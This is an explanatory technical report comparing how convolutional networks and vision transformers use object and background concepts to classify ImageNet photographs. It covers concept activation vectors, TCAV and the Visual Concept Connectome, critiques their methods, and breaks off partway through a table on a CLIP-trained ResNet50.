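# How convolutional networks and vision transformers combine object and background concepts to classify images

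## What is being compared when two image classifiers are compared by their concepts?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list, such as "tow truck" or "church". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which apply a long series of simple numerical operations to the image. Training on labelled photographs sets the adjustable numbers in these operations, called weights. This report compares two families of networks, convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers. CNNs date from the 1980s and became the standard after 2012. Vision transformers arrived in 2020, when researchers applied an architecture built for text, almost unchanged, to images.

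Convolutional networks and vision transformers can reach similar accuracy on the same photographs, but accuracy only measures how often they are right. Two networks can both answer "tow truck" for different reasons, one because of the crane on the back of the vehicle, the other partly because of the road underneath it. Comparing classifiers by their concepts means comparing which recurring patterns each network encodes internally, whether those patterns lie on the object or around it, and how much each pattern contributes to the answer.

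### From pixels to class scores

Both kinds of network are built from layers, each of which transforms a block of numbers and passes the result to the next. The numbers a layer outputs are called features. They are usually arranged in a coarse grid over the image, with one number per channel at each grid position. The last layer outputs a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one, with $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$ for class $c$. The network's confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

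A CNN builds its features with filters, which are small grids of weights, often three by three, that slide over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the results. The weights are the same at every position, so if a wheel moves from the left of the picture to the right, the response to it moves too. This property is called translation equivariance, and Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, call it the most important of the assumptions built into CNNs.

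A feature's receptive field is the region of the original photograph that can affect it. With 3×3 filters, this region is 3×3 pixels in the first layer, 5×5 in the second and 7×7 in the third, and it soon grows much faster because the network also coarsens its grid as it goes. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) lists receptive field widths of 10, 32, 80 and 176 pixels at four depths of a CNN called VGG16, on images 224 pixels wide. Early features in such a network can register an edge or a patch of brown, but only late ones can register a truck. At the end, a typical recent CNN averages each channel over the whole grid, and a linear layer turns the averages into logits.

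*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the original Vision Transformer, or ViT, which has almost none of this spatial machinery. ViT cuts the photograph into patches of 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned matrix turns the pixel values of each patch into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. One more token, the class token, corresponds to no patch and collects information about the whole image.

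The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in the base model. Each block has a step that mixes information between tokens, self-attention, and a step that processes every token separately. For self-attention, three learned matrices derive from each token a query, a key and a value. The network compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

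$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. The result updates the token. A token for a patch of tyre can thus draw on a patch of sky at the opposite corner in the very first block, which no early feature of VGG16 can do. After the last block a linear layer reads the class token and returns the logits.

### The networks and the photographs

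VGG, the simplest of the CNNs, stacks 3×3 filters. The numbers in VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet50 count the layers of weights. ResNet50 uses a method from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, in which each group of layers computes only a correction that the network adds to the group's input. This made it possible to train networks of up to 152 layers, eight times the depth of VGG. MobileNet saves computation by filtering each channel on its own and mixing the channels in a separate, lightweight step.

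DeiT is a transformer that keeps ViT's architecture but changes the training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that a ViT trained on a mid-sized dataset without strong regularisation (measures against overfitting) scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size, and that it needed 14 to 300 million images to perform well. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) presented a training recipe for smaller datasets. The recipe can include distillation, in which the transformer also learns from the outputs of another network, called the teacher. A CNN was a better teacher than a transformer of comparable performance.

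Swin and MViT bring back some of the layout of a CNN. In *Swin Transformer*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021) confined attention to windows of 7×7 patches, shifted the windows from one block to the next so that information could cross their borders, and merged neighbouring patches as the network got deeper. They also averaged the last grid instead of using a class token, and found this just as accurate. MViT, from *Multiscale Vision Transformers* by Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), keeps attention across the whole image but shrinks the grid in stages while adding channels. Its base version for video goes from 56×56 positions with 96 channels to 7×7 positions with 768.

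Liu, Mao and colleagues built ConvNeXt by changing a ResNet-50 step by step towards Swin, without adding attention. Before changing the architecture, they retrained the ResNet-50 with a transformer's training recipe, which raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%. Partway through the architectural changes, the network reached 81.4%, already higher than the small Swin model they were working towards. Retraining accounted for about half of the gain up to that point. So a comparison between an old ResNet-50 and a new transformer is also a comparison between training recipes, and any difference in their concepts may come from the architecture or the training.

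These accuracies refer to the most used version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs. The labels name objects and animals, such as tow truck, snowmobile, sturgeon and traffic light. The photographs show them where people photograph them, so snowmobiles tend to appear with snow and tow trucks with asphalt. Each label applies to the whole picture, without marking which pixels belong to the object. Training only raises the probability of the right label, and asphalt helps with that because it appears with tow trucks far more often than with guinea pigs. Asphalt alone isn't enough to identify a tow truck, since streetcars and go-karts also stand on it. We should therefore expect a network trained this way to make some use of the background, but this becomes a fault if the network's answer changes when the truck stands in a field.

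### What a concept is

A single feature is a number at a position, and a person can learn very little from it alone. A concept is a pattern that recurs across images and corresponds to a cluster or a direction in a layer's features. For example, if we cut fifty photographs of tow trucks into regions, the regions that show wheels produce similar lists of numbers at some layer. Treated as points in space, these lists lie close together and form a cluster, which is the concept. A person who has looked at the regions supplies the word "wheel", and the cluster may well contain things that the word leaves out.

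Kowal and colleagues studied this class in VGG16 with a method that finds such clusters at several layers and draws them as a graph, called the Visual Concept Connectome. Near the input they found oriented patterns and the colour brown. In the middle of the network, a "wheel" concept and an "asphalt" concept both fed into a later one they describe as "wheel on the road". At the last convolutional layer two concepts remained, one for the trucks and one for their surroundings (road, trees, people, the car being towed).

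The truck cluster is an object concept because its regions lie mainly on the thing the label names, and the other cluster is a background concept. The towed car is also an object, and it counts as background only because the class is "tow truck" and not "car". "Wheel on the road" includes both object and background, so its category depends on where most of its area falls.

In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in single neurons rather than clusters. They attached a word to each neuron, meaning one channel of a layer, and counted the words. They point out that other researchers treat concepts as directions, subspaces or entries in a large dictionary of patterns. The choice affects what a study can find, because a concept spread thinly over many neurons will form a cluster but may not match any single neuron well enough to label it. Dorszewski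 and colleagues kept only the labels that fitted well, which left some 310 to 330 of the 768 neurons in a typical layer. Among these, they found the same broad order in four vision transformers and in ResNet50. Colours dominate the early layers (in the first block of one ViT, nineteen neurons were labelled "green"), and objects and natural things dominate the late ones. Vision transformers can attend to the whole image from the first layer, but this does not seem to give them complex concepts that early.

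Most of the dispute concerns the final layer, meaning the last layer of features that a study probes before the class scores. In ResNet50, the obvious choice is the output of the last stage. The choice is less obvious in a ViT with a class token, because the linear layer computes the class scores from that token alone, and the patch tokens that leave the last block have no effect on them. Patch features that still affect the scores have to come from at least one block earlier, so "final" can mean slightly different things for two networks in the same study.

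### Three uses of the word "compositional"

Much of the literature asks which networks are more "compositional", and the word has at least three meanings in it.

Kowal and colleagues use "compositional" to describe how later concepts draw on earlier ones. Each link in their graph has a weight between 0 and 1 for how consistently one concept contributes to another, or to the class. They consider a network more compositional when the weights at a layer vary widely, reasoning that it then distinguishes important concepts from unimportant ones. Suppose the truck concept contributes to the class with a weight of 0.9 and the road concept with 0.3. The variance of the two weights is 0.09. If both contribute with 0.9, the variance is zero, although the classification still draws on two concepts. The measure therefore reflects how unequal the contributions are, which is not quite what "compositional"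 suggests in everyday use.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, compare behaviour that can be observed without examining a network's internals. They cover parts of an image and count how many of the partial views keep the network's confidence high. They call a network compositional if it builds its confidence jointly from many parts, so that hiding the crane lowers the probability of "tow truck" somewhat, and hiding a wheel as well lowers it further. Its behaviour is disjunctive if any one of several small sets of patches is enough for high confidence, such as the crane alone or the cab with its warning lights.

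In work on labelling neurons, "compositional" can refer to logic. A compositional label is a formula made of simpler concepts, such as "wheel AND NOT road" for a neuron that responds to wheels except where a road is in view. Dorszewski and colleagues mention the labelling method INVERT as an example of this approach. This meaning conflicts with the one in the occlusion study. If a network needed wheel AND crane, and its confidence collapsed when either was missing, it would be a clear example of composition in the logical sense. Jiang and colleagues distinguish this pattern from what they call compositional, because they require the confidence to survive the loss of a part.

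A network can therefore score high in one sense and low in another. For example, a network might have link weights of 1.0 for the truck and 0.2 for the road, with a truck concept that responds fully to the crane alone or to the cab alone. Its very unequal weights make it compositional by the graph measure, but its behaviour under occlusion is disjunctive. Another network might have weights of 0.9 for both truck and road, and its confidence might fall gradually as patches are hidden. It is hardly compositional by the graph measure but strongly so by the occlusion measure. In both cases, we still don't know whether a formula would describe any single neuron.

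The two studies provide little evidence on whether the two measures tend to agree across real networks, because their main comparisons have only ResNet50 in common. Kowal and colleagues used five networks in theirs, and Jiang and colleagues used thirteen.

### Shape, texture and background

Researchers also sort the evidence in a photograph by the kind of cue it offers. Shape is the outline of a thing and the arrangement of its parts. Texture is a local surface pattern that repeats, like tread or foliage, and that remains recognisable in a small cut-out. Background is everything outside the labelled object. It is easy to run the last two together, since so much background is grass, water or tarmac, and a network that responds to grass seems to have both weaknesses at once. But shape and texture are kinds of pattern, while background is a place in the image, and each place has patterns of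 both kinds:

| | On the tow truck | Around it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | outline of cab and crane, wheels in a row | line of the kerb, outline of the trees |
| Texture | painted metal, tyre tread | grain of the asphalt, foliage |

A network might classify a truck from the truck alone, using the texture of its paint and tread. Another might rely on the road, recognising it by its converging edges rather than its grain. Pasting the truck onto a beach replaces the background but keeps the truck's own shape and texture. A cue-conflict test combines the shape of one class with the texture of another to test which the network relies on. Whether a network's answer changes on the beach does not establish whether it will use shape or texture when the two conflict.

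## How are concepts and the links between them extracted from a network?

Researchers can record the features at each layer of a trained network, but these features are numbers without labels such as "asphalt". For one photograph, the last stage of ResNet50 produces 7 × 7 positions with 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers. To extract a concept, researchers find a pattern in these numbers that a person can recognise. They then extract links by measuring whether strengthening this pattern at one layer also strengthens a pattern at a later layer or a class score. The Visual Concept Connectome (VCC) does both, and its way of measuring links comes from an older method in which a person chooses the concept beforehand.

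### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by example images. For stripes, they collect striped images and random images, and record each image's features at some layer $l$. They flatten the whole grid of features into one list, so each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number in the layer. They then train a linear classifier to find a flat boundary between the striped and random images. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes, $v_C^l$. In some experiments, thirty images from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

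One way to check a CAV is to sort new pictures by how closely their features align with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs wear suits and ties. This suggests that the CAV captured something real about the examples used to make it, but also included whatever tends to appear with the concept in those examples.

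To measure how much a class depends on the concept, they use a directional derivative. Let $f_l(x)$ be the features of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_{l,k}$ the function that computes the logit of class $k$ from those features. The sensitivity of the class to concept $C$ is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l .$$

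The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ gives the logit's rate of change with respect to each feature, and the dot product gives its rate of change along the CAV. In a layer with only two features, if the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so a small step towards stripes raises the zebra logit. If the gradient for another photograph is (0.5, −1), then $S = 0.3 - 0.8 = -0.5$, and the same step lowers the logit.

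The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of a class's images for which $S$ is positive. If $S$ is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.8. A score of 0.5 is neutral, and a score near 0 means that the concept lowers the class's logit in nearly all of the images. The score doesn't depend on the size of $S$, so a concept that raises the logit by a tiny amount in every photograph scores 1, while one that raises it by a lot in 60% of them scores 0.6. Kim and colleagues point out that a different measure could take the size into account.

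In two widely used CNNs, TCAV showed that red mattered for classifying fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. The husky is next to the labelled object, so TCAV can detect background concepts as well as object concepts. TCAV's results also closely matched the right answers on a dataset built so that those answers could be approximated independently.

### Cutting the photographs into segments

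TCAV can only test a concept that someone has thought of, whereas discovery methods generate candidate concepts themselves. An earlier discovery method, Automatic Concept Explanations (ACE), cut photographs into regions of similar colour and grouped the regions by their features at a single layer. Kowal and colleagues object that these candidates may not match what the layer encodes, because ACE uses the network's features to group the regions but not to choose their boundaries. They therefore cut the photographs according to the network's own features.

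The method takes fifty photographs of one class and a set of layers as input. Most of the comparisons use four layers, spread roughly evenly through each network. The last of these is the final stage in ResNet50, the last convolutional layer in VGG16, the last of sixteen blocks in MViT and the eleventh of twelve in ViT-b, the base-sized Vision Transformer.

The method segments each photograph starting at the last selected layer and working backwards. A clustering algorithm called maskSLIC first groups grid positions with similar features, producing perhaps one region for the truck and another for the road. The method then scales the truck region up to the finer grid of the previous selected layer and clusters again inside it, which may separate the cab, the crane and the wheels. It does the same inside the road region and repeats the process down to the earliest selected layer, so each segment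 from an earlier layer lies within a segment from a later one.

The silhouette method chooses the number of regions, favouring one for which positions resemble their own cluster much more than the nearest other cluster. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that a different rule could produce different graphs, but they don't consider this serious because silhouettes consistently gave them meaningful segments. However, a silhouette score needs at least two clusters, so it can never favour leaving a photograph whole. If a network tends to end up with one object region and one background region, the procedure may have contributed to that.

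### Grouping segments into concepts

Kowal and colleagues next look for segments that resemble each other across the fifty photographs. For each segment, they set everything outside it to zero, pass the masked picture through the network again, and average the resulting features over all positions. They don't reuse the features they have already recorded because the features at a wheel, for example, also contain information about its surroundings. Masking removes this context, but it produces pictures unlike any the network was trained on, such as a wheel surrounded by black.

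K-means then clusters the averaged features. It places a chosen number of centres among the features, assigns each feature to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned features, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Each final centre, or centroid, represents one concept and becomes a node in the graph.

Following ACE, Kowal and colleagues start with 25 clusters per layer and then remove the small ones. ACE used one minimum size. The VCC needs different minimums because layers differ in how many segments they have, and it removes any cluster with fewer members than

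$$Y=-102+\frac{217}{1+e^{-0.0004\,t}}.$$

Kowal and colleagues do not define $t$, but their reason for the formula suggests that it is the number of segments at the layer. If the last layer has two segments from each of fifty photographs, then $t = 100$ and the minimum cluster size is $Y \approx 8.7$. With 25 clusters, the average is four segments, so a cluster has to be more than twice the average size to survive. An early layer might have 1,000 segments, which gives $Y \approx 28$ and an average of forty, so even a cluster well below the average can survive. On this reading of $t$, the pruning alone would tend to leave fewer concepts in later layers. The same rule applies to both kinds of network, so this is a bigger problem for the absolute number of concepts than for comparisons between networks.

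### Measuring the links

Kowal and colleagues identify the links, or edges, between concepts with an extension of TCAV called interlayer testing with CAVs (ITCAV). TCAV tests whether a concept contributes to a class, whereas ITCAV tests whether it contributes to another concept at a later layer.

Let $q_j$ be a concept at an earlier layer $j$, say "wheel", and $q_l$ a concept at a later layer $l$, say "wheel on the road". A linear classifier trained on the wheel segments and on random images gives the CAV of the earlier concept, $V_{q_j}$. For each segment $x$ that belongs to the later concept, the sensitivity is

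$$S_{q_j,q_l}(x)=\nabla\big(\lVert f_l(f_j(x))-q_l\rVert_2\big)\cdot V_{q_j}.$$

Here $f_j(x)$ stands for the segment's features at layer $j$, and $f_l(f_j(x))$ for the features the network computes from them at layer $l$. The vertical bars with the subscript 2 denote the straight-line distance from the layer-$l$ features to the centroid $q_l$. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the rate at which this distance changes with each feature at layer $j$, and the dot product gives the change for a small step towards "wheel".

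Reducing the later layer to a single distance makes the calculation practical, because the method would otherwise have to compute the effect of every earlier feature on every later one. The distance is also consistent with the clustering step, because k-means uses the same one.

The edge weight is the share of the later concept's segments with a positive sensitivity:

$$e_{q_j,q_l}=\frac{\big|\{x\in M_{q_l}:S_{q_j,q_l}(x)>0\}\big|}{|M_{q_l}|}$$

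where $M_{q_l}$ is the set of segments that belong to the later concept, and the bars count the members of a set. Suppose "wheel on the road" has 50 segments and the step towards "wheel" brings 46 of them closer to its centroid. The edge weight is then 46/50 = 0.92.

Kowal and colleagues describe a whole layer by the average of its edge weights and their variance, the mean squared distance from that average. Three concepts with weights of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 have a variance of about 0.0004, compared with about 0.07 for weights of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.30. When a layer has only two weights, the variance is a quarter of their squared difference, so losing or gaining one concept can change it a lot.

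Each weight also has to pass a statistical test. Kowal and colleagues calculate twenty more scores with different sets of random images and drop the link if they can't distinguish its weight from 0.5. Some links close to neutral will therefore be missing from the graph, which affects the average and the variance.

### Which sign, and which threshold?

As printed, the sensitivity formula contradicts Kowal and colleagues' explanation of it. In the formula, a positive $S$ means that the step towards "wheel" moves the features away from "wheel on the road". Kowal and colleagues say $S$ should be positive because the step moves the features closer. Kowal's doctoral dissertation, *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time* (2025), repeats the formula and the explanation unchanged.

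The code for TCAV offers a likely solution. *Gradient of activation arrays*, a question on the PyTorch forum, includes a function attributed to Kim. According to a comment in the function, its gradient points in the direction that lowers the probability of the class, so the function counts the negative products instead of the positive ones. The gradient of a distance likewise points away from the target, so counting negative products would give the result that Kowal and colleagues describe. The published descriptions of the VCC don't establish whether its software does this. The worked example above follows the explanation and counts a segment when the distance shrinks.

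The threshold also differs between the formula, which counts sensitivities above 0, and the pseudocode in the appendix, which counts only those above 1. Zero is more plausible, because the statistical test uses 0.5 as the neutral value, and a random direction would be expected to score 0.5 only if the threshold were 0. A threshold of 1 would also make the weights depend on the numerical scale of the features, which varies between layers and networks.

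The published weights are also ambiguous. For ResNet50, Kowal and colleagues report that links from the first of the four layers have an average weight of 0.41, which is below neutral. Early colours and edges may lead away from many later concepts, but a reversed sign or a threshold above zero could also produce this average.

Reversing the sign would turn a weight of 0.92 into 0.08 and change the layer's average accordingly. The variance would stay the same, because replacing every weight $e$ with $1-e$ preserves the size of the differences between weights. A different threshold could change both the average and the variance.

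Neither problem affects the links from the last selected layer to the class, because Kowal and colleagues use the standard TCAV score there, which involves no distance. But in ResNet50, the score from a single CAV doesn't measure how strongly a concept affects the class. Only averaging and a linear layer separate the last features from the logits, so the gradient of a logit is the same for every photograph. $S$ then has the same sign for every photograph, and the score can only be 0 or 1. If the truck and the road both raise the "tow truck" logit, both score 1, even if the truck has ten times the effect. Values in between can only come from averaging over several CAVs, concepts or classes.

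In ViT-b, the features from the eleventh block still pass through another block, with its own attention step, before they affect the logits. The gradient therefore differs between photographs, and a single CAV can score anything from 0 to 1. So the final edge weights of ResNet50 and ViT-b could differ simply because different calculations follow the selected layer. This argument holds exactly when the score is based on gradients of the logit, as Kim and colleagues define it. The comment in the TCAV code refers instead to the class probability, whose gradient varies between photographs even in ResNet50.

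### How Kowal and colleagues validated the method

They tested the three steps separately. For the segments, they compared the average size at each layer with the receptive field, on the grounds that a layer can't encode a pattern larger than the region it receives information from. The sizes, as percentages of the image, were:

| Network and method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
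| ResNet50, VCC | 4.2 | 11.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| VGG16, VCC | 3.5 | 6.8 | 15.5 | 46.8 |
| MViT, VCC | 7.5 | 15.2 | 28.1 | 50.1 |
| ViT-b, VCC | 10.0 | 24.4 | 35.8 | 54.1 |
| All four networks, ACE | 1.3–2.8 | 1.0–2.4 | 1.9–2.5 | 2.1–2.4 |

ACE's segments stay at about 2% because it cuts the image by colour, whichever layer it studies. The VCC's segments grow with depth because the method makes early segments by cutting up later ones. Kowal and colleagues describe this result as expected by design. It shows that the segmentation works as intended, but not that a ViT-b layer encodes patterns of that size, especially as every layer of a ViT can receive information from the whole image.

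Kowal and colleagues tested the concepts by suppressing them while the network classified images from 50 classes. At each of the four layers, they picked one discovered concept at random and subtracted its direction from the features, $z \leftarrow z-\epsilon\, q/\lVert q\rVert_2$, gradually increasing the strength $\epsilon$. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. For MobileNetV3, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.24 for concepts and 0.32 for random directions (a smaller area means a faster fall).

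This is better evidence than the segment sizes because it shows how changing the network's features affects its predictions. However, random directions are a weak baseline. In ResNet50, the features at the end of each stage are all zero or positive, so the centroids have no negative components, while random directions can. Subtracting almost any typical feature vector might therefore disrupt the predictions more than subtracting a random one. Subtracting concepts that belong to another class would have been a harder test.

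For the edges, the test was whether strong connections to a class go with high logits for it. Kowal and colleagues define the average path strength of a concept as the average edge weight along all its routes to the class:

$$\mathrm{APS}=\frac{1}{PL}\sum_{p,\,l} w_{p,l}$$

where $P$ is the number of routes, $L$ the number of edges in each, and $w_{p,l}$ the weight of edge $l$ on route $p$. If a wheel concept has one route with weights of 0.92 and 0.95 and another with 0.60 and 0.30, the routes average 0.935 and 0.45, and the path strength is about 0.69. They compared this number with the sum of the class logits that the network gives when it sees the concept's masked segments on their own.

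The two measures rose together in every network they tested. In the plots in Kowal's dissertation, a straight line accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the logit sums for VGG16 ($r^2$ = 0.66) and about half for ViT-b ($r^2$ = 0.48). Part of this correlation could be an effect of depth. Concepts in later layers tend to have higher edge weights, but their segments are also larger, so they show more of the object and may well produce higher logits for that reason alone. The logit sum also depends on how many segments a concept has. Comparing concepts within one layer, using the average logit instead of the sum, would avoid both problems.

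Kowal and colleagues also used the graphs to examine individual mistakes, such as a photograph of a tricycle that ResNet50 classified as a rickshaw. They built a graph for each class, cut the photograph into segments, and checked which class's concepts each segment was closest to. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts, but the folding hood and background matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer onwards. They claim only that these concepts may have caused the error, which is plausible. They could have tested this by replacing the background or removing the hood from the picture.

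### Weaknesses of concept activation vectors

Every edge in a VCC depends on a CAV, so the known problems of CAVs carry over to the graph. One is that even a random set of images produces a CAV. The ResNet50 layer with 100,352 numbers has far more dimensions than there are example images, so a flat boundary can separate almost any two small sets of points in it. Many boundaries can separate the same two sets, and which one the classifier finds depends partly on the random images that the concept's examples are compared with.

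Kim and colleagues respond to this by training the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with different random images. They keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5, and they use a stricter significance level because they test more than one hypothesis. This removes directions that change with each set of random images. A concept that passes may still matter little, because with enough runs even a tiny effect becomes significant. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average is 4.5 standard errors from 0.5 after 500 runs but only 0.9 after 20. The VCC uses 20 sets of random images, so it is less likely to accept such tiny effects but more likely to miss weak effects that are real.

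The VCC may also have introduced a new form of this problem. Its examples of a concept are masked segments on a black background, but Kowal and colleagues describe the comparison set only as random images. If they did not mask those too, the classifier could separate the two sets partly by the black areas, and every CAV would include a component for "mostly black picture".

Another weakness is that a CAV may depend on position. Because Kim and colleagues flatten the whole grid into one vector, the same channel counts as a different feature at each position. If the wheels in the example images are all near the bottom, the CAV may represent "wheel near the bottom". Averaging the features over all positions before training the classifier would prevent this but also discard information about layout. Kowal and colleagues average before they cluster, but their formulas for the CAV omit this step.

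CAVs for related concepts also overlap. Kim and colleagues give the example of brown hair and black hair, whose directions are far from perpendicular, so a test for one partly measures the other. They address this with a relative CAV, which they find by training the classifier to separate brown hair from black hair instead of from random images. It points from black hair to brown hair and leaves out what they share. The VCC uses random images for every concept, so its links from "wheel" and "tyre" may largely measure the same thing.

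Finally, a CAV belongs to one layer, and the same example images can lead to different TCAV scores at different layers. *GCAV* (2025) is meant to make these scores agree. It creates one global CAV for a concept and trains a decoder for each layer to turn it into a CAV for that layer. The training balances consistency between layers with similarity to the original CAVs. This is useful for getting a single answer to whether stripes matter for zebras. It is less suited to tracing how a network builds up a concept, because stripes may really matter more at one layer than at another, and training for consistency could remove that difference.

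### Other ways to follow concepts through a network

Before the VCC, most methods for discovering concepts worked on one layer at a time. According to Kowal and colleagues, a method called CRAFT took a concept from the last layer of a CNN and searched earlier layers for its parts, but it did not measure how much each part contributed. Another method turned a CNN into a graph of object parts, starting from individual filters. It could not represent textures or colours as concepts, and it did not account for channels that encode several concepts at once.

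*Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) returns to individual neurons. The method starts from a given query instead of photographs of one class. It repeatedly checks which neurons are connected, and counts two as connected only if they depend on each other functionally and agree in meaning. This produces several circuits, each representing one concept relevant to the query. The method shows in more detail than the VCC where a concept is located in the network, and it needs no fixed number of clusters. However, because its nodes are individual neurons, thinly spread concepts may be harder to capture than with centroids.

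None of these methods matches a concept in one network with its counterpart in another. The VCC compares networks using summary numbers, such as the number of concepts and the variance of the edge weights, and two networks could have the same numbers but entirely different concepts. Another method in Kowal's dissertation looks for matching concepts across transformers that process video. Applied to four networks trained for different tasks, it found 40 groups of matching concepts, with an average matching score of 17.1, compared with 0.6 for all possible combinations. One of these groups followed an object through the video in all four networks. A similar search could show whether the truck and road concepts in ResNet50 correspond to those in ViT-b, which can't be determined from the edge weights alone.

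## Do the final layers of the two kinds of network hold different object and background concepts?

Both kinds of network seem to end with about two concepts per class, typically one for the object and one for its background. The main difference Kowal and colleagues report is that the weights linking these concepts to the class vary more in transformers than in CNNs. They also describe a CNN with more background concepts than a transformer, but this observation comes from one class in two networks.

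### Five networks and fifty classes

Kowal and colleagues made VCCs for three CNNs (ResNet50, VGG16 and MobileNetV3) and two transformers (ViT-b and MViT). They picked 50 ImageNet classes at random and built a four-layer graph for each class in each network. At each layer, they averaged four measures over the classes: the number of concepts left after pruning, the branching factor, and the mean and variance of the edge weights. The branching factor is roughly the number of links per concept, and they use it as a sign of how widely a network distributes its representation of a class.

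In all five networks, early layers have many weakly linked concepts and late layers have a few strongly linked ones. Kowal and colleagues explain that early features are colours and textures that many classes share, while late features are more specific to a class. The branching factor falls from layer to layer in the CNNs but stays about level in the transformers until the final layer, where all the networks converge on about two concepts.

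The final edge weights vary more in the two transformers than in the convolutional networks. Kowal and colleagues infer that transformers are better at telling important concepts from unimportant ones, and suggest that this might help explain the transformers' accuracy. On a poster, they describe the same result as "more compositional" concepts, using the word in its graph-based sense.

The variances themselves are small. In the plot by Kowal and colleagues, the axis goes up to about 0.03. If a layer has two links, a variance of 0.03 means that their weights are about 0.35 apart, such as 0.95 and 0.60, and a variance of 0.01 means that they are 0.2 apart. (The plot's legend lists MobileNet-v2 instead of MobileNetV3, probably by mistake, as the layer list in the appendix fits MobileNetV3.)

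Five networks are also a small sample. If architecture had no effect on the variance, the two transformers would still rank first and second by chance one time in ten. Four measures at four layers give sixteen chances for a pattern like this to appear. Using fifty classes makes each network's average more precise, but it doesn't add networks. The five differ in age, size and training as well as in whether they use attention.

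### The tow truck comparison

The evidence for the claim about background concepts is much narrower. To illustrate the difference in variance, Kowal and colleagues drew the last two layers of the "tow truck" graphs for ResNet50 and MViT. More than half of ResNet50's concepts were mainly background, while MViT had only one background concept. They don't report this count for the other 49 classes or the other three networks. They also don't say how much of a concept's area must lie off the truck for it to count as background. With so few concepts, a single borderline case like "wheel on the road" could decide whether most of ResNet50's concepts count as background.

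Their graphs of other CNNs show a more even split between object and background concepts. VGG16's graph for the same class ends with one concept for the trucks and one for the surroundings. For the class "jay" in GoogLeNet, an older CNN, the final layer has two bird concepts (blue jays and other jays) and two background concepts. In both graphs, the object and background concepts have strong links to the class. This supports the view that CNNs use background concepts, but not that background concepts usually outnumber object concepts.

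The appendix has a four-layer graph for each of the five networks, but each graph shows a different class: an ant for ResNet50, a church for VGG16, a guinea pig for MobileNetV3, a crutch for MViT and a snowmobile for ViT-b. Kowal and colleagues observe that the CNNs' late concepts tend to cover either the whole object or the whole background. In ViT-b, the final concepts range from small patches to entire images. Snowmobiles and ants have different surroundings, so these differences could come from the classes as easily as from the networks.

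Some concepts in ViT-b cover the entire photograph, so they can't usefully be assigned to either the object or the background. A rule based on area would classify such a concept by how much of the photograph the snowmobile fills, which depends on how close the photographer stood.

### Graphs of every layer

Kowal and colleagues also built graphs that include every layer of VGG16, MobileNetV3 and MViT, and of ResNet50 and ViT-b in the appendix. Each graph takes about 36 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 15 minutes for a four-layer graph, and they used only ten classes. These are the first ten on their list of fifty, so the results examine some of the same classes in more detail and are not an independent check.

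The number of concepts peaks at about twenty, some 30–40% of the way through the network, and then falls to two. The branching factor is between 5 and 15 for much of the network and also ends near two. Edge-weight variance is highest in the early layers and lower in the deeper ones, but in the transformers it rises again at the final layer. Kowal and colleagues found that ViT-b's final variance was higher than ResNet50's, so the main difference between the two kinds of network appears in both sets of graphs.

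The mean edge weights are less consistent with the four-layer results. They fall in the later layers of VGG16 and drop sharply before the final layer of MobileNetV3, but stay about level in MViT. In ResNet50 and ViT-b, they are level until the final layer and then rise. Late concepts are therefore not "fewer but stronger" in every network. The pattern also does not separate CNNs from transformers, since ResNet50 resembles ViT-b more than it resembles VGG16. The discrepancy may arise partly because links in the all-layer graphs join neighbouring layers, while links in the four-layer graphs skip several. Kowal and colleagues say that the two kinds of link behave very differently.

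The final step also uses a different measure (TCAV) from the earlier steps (ITCAV). A jump in the mean weight at the final layer and the transformers' rise in variance may both come from this change. This makes it hard to compare the final layer with earlier ones in the same network, but it doesn't affect comparisons between networks at the final layer, since they all have TCAV scores there.

### A ResNet50 trained on captions

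Kowal and colleagues also compared the standard ResNet50 with a version trained by CLIP. This method trains an image network and a text network together, so that a photograph and its caption produce similar vectors. To classify a photograph, they compared its vector with the vector for "a photo of a tow truck", and likewise for the other classes. The averages were:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
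|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, ResNet50 | 10.447 | 8.000 | 5.106 | 2.957 |
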